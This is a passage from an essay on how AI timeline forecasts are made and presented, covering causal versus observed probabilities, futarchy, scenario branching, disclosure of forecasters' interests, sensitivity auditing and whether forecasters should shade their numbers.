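In this example, a pause cuts the chance of AGI within five years from 80% to 50% when AI is advancing fast, and from 20% to 10% when it is advancing slowly. Yet AGI arrives within five years in 46% of the futures with a pause and only 26% of those without one, because governments mostly pause when AGI is already close. An official who read the 46% and 26% as the effect of pausing would wrongly conclude that a pause speeds AI up.

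To find the effect of the decision, suppose that governments paused in all 200 futures. AGI would arrive in 50 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones, or 30% overall. If governments never paused, it would arrive in 80 of the fast ones and 20 of the slow ones, or 50%. Statisticians write these probabilities as P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if we bring B about, to distinguish them from P(A|B), the chance of A given that we observe B.

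The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, applies this distinction to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions using conditional prediction markets. Suppose traders expect a lower Tesla share price if the board fires Elon Musk. They may think firing him would hurt the company, or only that the board would fire him if the company were already in trouble. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that traders would favour a harmful policy if adopting it were a sign of underlying strength.

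Promising to follow the market does not remove the problem. Suppose an organiser will flip a bent coin only if the price of a contract that pays a dollar on heads ends above 50 cents, and will refund traders otherwise. A trader who thinks the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads should offer more than 40 cents, because the flip will probably go ahead only if other traders have discovered that the coin favours heads.

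Hanson had warned in 2013 that such prices mislead when decision-makers know things that traders do not. He replied to Dynomight that prices converge on the most profitable conditional estimate, and that this is the one to use. His reply does not help the official in the example, because 46% and 26% are both correct and a trader could profit from either. Dynomight still wants more of these markets, but would treat them sceptically, as one piece of evidence.

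The ambiguity affects forecasts that assume no slowdown. In the example, the chance of AGI "without a pause" is 26% if that means "in futures where nobody happens to pause", and 50% if it means "if nobody paused, whatever they saw". The AI Futures Project presumably means the second, since it describes the fastest feasible progress, and it could easily say so. Nobody can fully check such a forecast, though, because only one of the two branches, a pause or no pause, will happen.

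### Decision points and branches

Saffron Huang objected that readers of AI 2027 could not see where anyone might have changed the story. AI 2027 drew much of its scenario from war games, whose players see the results of their own choices, but Huang pointed out that readers of the finished story do not. Jessica Dai suggested marking each tipping point with the action by a government, company or other actor that would have changed the outcome. For AI 2027, such a list might include OpenBrain's security before the theft of Agent-2 and its decision to let AI run most of its research. Each entry could include who decides, by when, and roughly how far a different choice would move the forecast date.

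Five yes-or-no decisions branch into 32 stories, so a forecaster has to pick the two or three that matter most. That choice may reflect her politics.

She can then give each remaining scenario the same length, detail and prominence, as the British government's five AI scenarios for 2030 roughly did. This reduces the impression that one path is the default. Equal space also suggests equal odds, so she should print her probability beside each title. Writing several detailed stories is slow, though, and readers may still remember only the most frightening one.

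### The effect of publishing

Hardly any AI forecasters estimate how a forecast will affect the world. Kokotajlo did when he remarked that AI 2027 would not influence events that much, but he gave no figure. A rough calculation is possible with the invented growth rate from the earlier toy model, in which effective compute grows 9.75-fold a year.

If a forecast leads investors to keep effective compute 1% higher than it would have been, AGI arrives about 1.6 days sooner (365 × ln 1.01 / ln 9.75). If the same forecast also adds one percentage point to the chance that governments freeze all progress for a year, that delays AGI by about 3.7 days on average. These effects are small enough that the forecaster can ignore them when choosing a date. She would have to account for her influence if she persuaded a government to double the available compute, because AGI would then arrive almost four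 months sooner.

Some readers will think the forecaster vain for trying this calculation, and it leaves out much of what worries critics, such as companies that race harder because they expect rivals to. But it turns a vague charge into a claim that people can examine. A year later, she can list the investors and officials who cited her work.

### Stakes and revisions

Forecasters can answer the charge that their forecasts serve hidden interests by disclosing more. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) proposes that journals and government agencies could ask modellers to discuss a model's purpose, funding, validation and assumptions. Sarma and colleagues already do some of this, explaining that RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts paid for their report and pointing readers to a list of donors.

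AI forecasters often have stakes besides grants, including shares, jobs at AI companies, investment funds and bets. They could usefully disclose who would gain if readers believed their forecasts. Aschenbrenner's fund, for example, stood to gain if readers believed his.

Forecasters should also disclose who produced their data. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard after tuning it for conversational style, and this version differed substantially from the model Meta released. A forecaster who used that score would have repeated a result that favored Meta, even with no stake in the company. Disclosure also has a drawback, since some readers will skip an argument once they see a declared interest.

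A log of revisions makes it harder for a forecaster to present her latest date as the one she always believed. The AI Futures Project publishes regular updates, but as separate posts, which people who saw only the original scenario may never find. A log at the top of the first page would reach more of them. It should also distinguish revisions based on new evidence from those based on new definitions. For example, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier between April and August 2026, but part of the change may reflect the group's clearer statement of what it was forecasting.

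Frequent revisions can make a forecaster look indecisive, and they can expose a real fault if they keep going in the same direction. Readers can then predict the next revision, and she should probably have changed her forecast by more already.

### Auditing a timeline model

Other modelling fields have procedures for finding weak assumptions. Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs change a model's result most. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) proposed extending it to sensitivity auditing, which also examines who built a model, for what purpose and what they left out. They want the people affected to take part alongside experts. In *Sensitivity auditing*, Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) give the current version of the seven rules for such an audit, which the table applies to AI.

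| Rule | Question for an AI timeline model |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Would a much simpler calculation give the same date? |
| Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude | Which assumptions about budgets and laws are missing from the summary? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did the modellers narrow a range to get a usable answer? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Which input moves the date most, and did the modellers point it out first? |
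| Aim for transparency | Can an outsider run the model? |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Do the people affected need an arrival date, or something else? |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Did the modellers vary all the inputs together? |

The Dutch public health institute estimated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands, out of about 110. Researchers looking for assumptions in the calculation found 35. The one they ranked first was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had asked the institute to assume. The most problematic assumptions were hidden in figures the institute had borrowed from other disciplines. An AI timeline model that borrows estimates of the brain's computing capacity, or METR's task lengths, could have the same weakness.

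Kokotajlo's simplest calculation can illustrate the last rule. It reached May 2028 from three inputs: the current coding uplift minus one, the level an Automated Coder would need, and the time the first figure takes to double. Suppose each input could be wrong by a factor of two. Changing one input at a time gives dates from mid-2027 to early 2030, while changing all three together gives dates from early 2027 to late 2031. The outer dates are unlikely because they require all three errors to shift the date in the same direction, but a modeller who tested one input at a time would miss them.

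Pedigree scoring adds a judgement of how well founded each input is. It is part of NUSAP, a system Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced in 1990. In the guide from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, experts score an input from 0 to 4 on four criteria: how closely it represents the thing of interest, how much it rests on direct measurement, how sound the method is, and whether anyone has checked it independently. The input's strength is the sum of its scores divided by 16. The scores below are illustrative, and other assessors could reasonably give different ones.

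| Input to Kokotajlo's calculation | Closeness | Measurement | Method | Checking | Strength | Effect of an error by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift minus one: 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 5 months either way |
| Uplift minus one of an Automated Coder: 19 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 months either way |
| Doubling time: 5 months | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 11 months earlier or 21 later |

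The low scores for measurement reflect how badly people judge their own speed. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

The threshold of 19 has the weakest support, but the doubling time affects the date far more, so measuring the doubling time better would improve the forecast most. PBL recommends making this comparison by plotting how well each assumption is supported against how much it affects the result. PBL also shows the lowest and highest scores that experts give, instead of the average, so that readers can see how much the experts disagree.

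The method works on large models too. *Towards a Synthesis* describes its use on an energy model with more than 300 parameters. Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005) report in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* that it was useful in four case studies of varying complexity.

Audits take time, and they can hurt the modeller. The economist Edward Leamer thought that thorough sensitivity analyses were rarely used because "their honesty seems destructive". When researchers explained the assumptions in one estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident, stakeholders largely rejected the model. Opponents can also deliberately exaggerate doubt, as tobacco companies did about smoking. An auditor therefore has to ask the same questions about a critic's figures.

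A modeller should also avoid more precision than the evidence supports. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto in *Nature*, gives the example of a forecast that Britain would have 510,000 COVID-19 deaths if it did nothing. The modellers' analysis, which varied only one parameter, gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Lifland's 10% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive after October 2070 raises the same problem, because nobody can justify naming a month 44 years ahead. The manifesto calls for full disclosure rather than an end to quantification.

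Sarma and colleagues recommend independent checks, which would include comparing old predictions with outcomes. They propose basing this work in universities, civil society, government and international partnerships, so that it stays independent and continues over time. So far it has depended largely on volunteers such as titotal.

### One forecast, before and after

In their own summary, Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI researchers "puts the median at 2047 for high-level machine intelligence", 13 years earlier than a survey conducted a year before. By the practices above, the statement might become:

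> In 2023, AI researchers who answered a survey by AI Impacts gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. Researchers surveyed a year earlier had said 2060. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 2023 answer was 2116. Other changes in wording can move answers by ten to 15 years. Each researcher made their own guess about future investment and regulation. *Revised September 2026: the next survey gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.*

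RAND's report already gives the later date for full automation in the next sentence and explains the effect of wording in a footnote, so the rewrite mainly moves these qualifications to where readers will see them. The rewrite is several times as long, and a journalist will cut it. A shorter version that keeps the main point is "2042 or 2098, depending on whether you ask about tasks or occupations".

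Rewording a forecast cannot add information that the survey did not collect. AI Impacts could make the date conditional on a decision by asking a random half of its respondents to suppose that a law halves the growth of computing power from next year, and the other half to suppose that no such law passes. The difference between the two groups' dates would show how much researchers think the law would matter. Because the question imposes the law whatever happens to AI, it would also avoid the confusion between the two meanings of "if".

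### Whether to shade the number

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI would arrive in 9 years if she kept quiet, and in 10 if she published a forecast of 10 years, because governments would respond. Publishing 10 is honest because she expects it to happen, but publishing 3 to frighten governments into a longer delay is shading the forecast, even if it works.

Shading a forecast takes a decision away from the people who are supposed to make it. In the earlier example, a $10 billion safeguard against AI accidents was worth its cost if the chance of accelerating progress was above about 2.2%. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is 1% but publishes 3% because an accident would be so terrible. The official has already counted the damage from an accident, so he counts it twice and funds a safeguard that costs $1.8 billion more than it saves on average. If the forecaster thinks the official undervalues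 the damage, she should dispute his estimate of it rather than change the probability.

Shading also fails once people suspect it. Readers will try to correct for it, but they won't know by how much, and honest forecasters will lose credibility too. Other forecasters may use a shaded figure in their own models and surveys. The forecaster who shades it may also misjudge the reaction, as when a date meant to frighten officials attracts investors instead.

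She could publish both figures, 9 years if nobody reacts and 10 with the reaction she expects. This makes her influence clear, and it suits a forecast that might change a major policy. But the second figure depends on a guess about other people's behaviour, and nobody can check the first once she has published. Readers may also quote whichever figure they prefer.

Forecasters could also separate the forecast from the advocacy, as when a weather service predicts a flood and the local authority decides whether to evacuate. One group would finalise the number before the campaigners saw it. Small organisations may not have enough people for this, and the forecasters would still make partly political choices about which question to answer and when to publish. Readers given a frightening date without advice can also feel helpless, as Huang's friend did. Publishing the forecast and the advice on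 the same day, under different authors, would address that problem.

Holding AI 2027 back until its recommendations were ready, as Huang suggested, would have delayed it by about fifteen months, and the dates of some of its early predictions would have passed by then. The forecasters could have protected their record by depositing a sealed copy with a third party. But a sealed forecast can't warn anyone, and people who had already seen it could meanwhile invest or lobby based on it.
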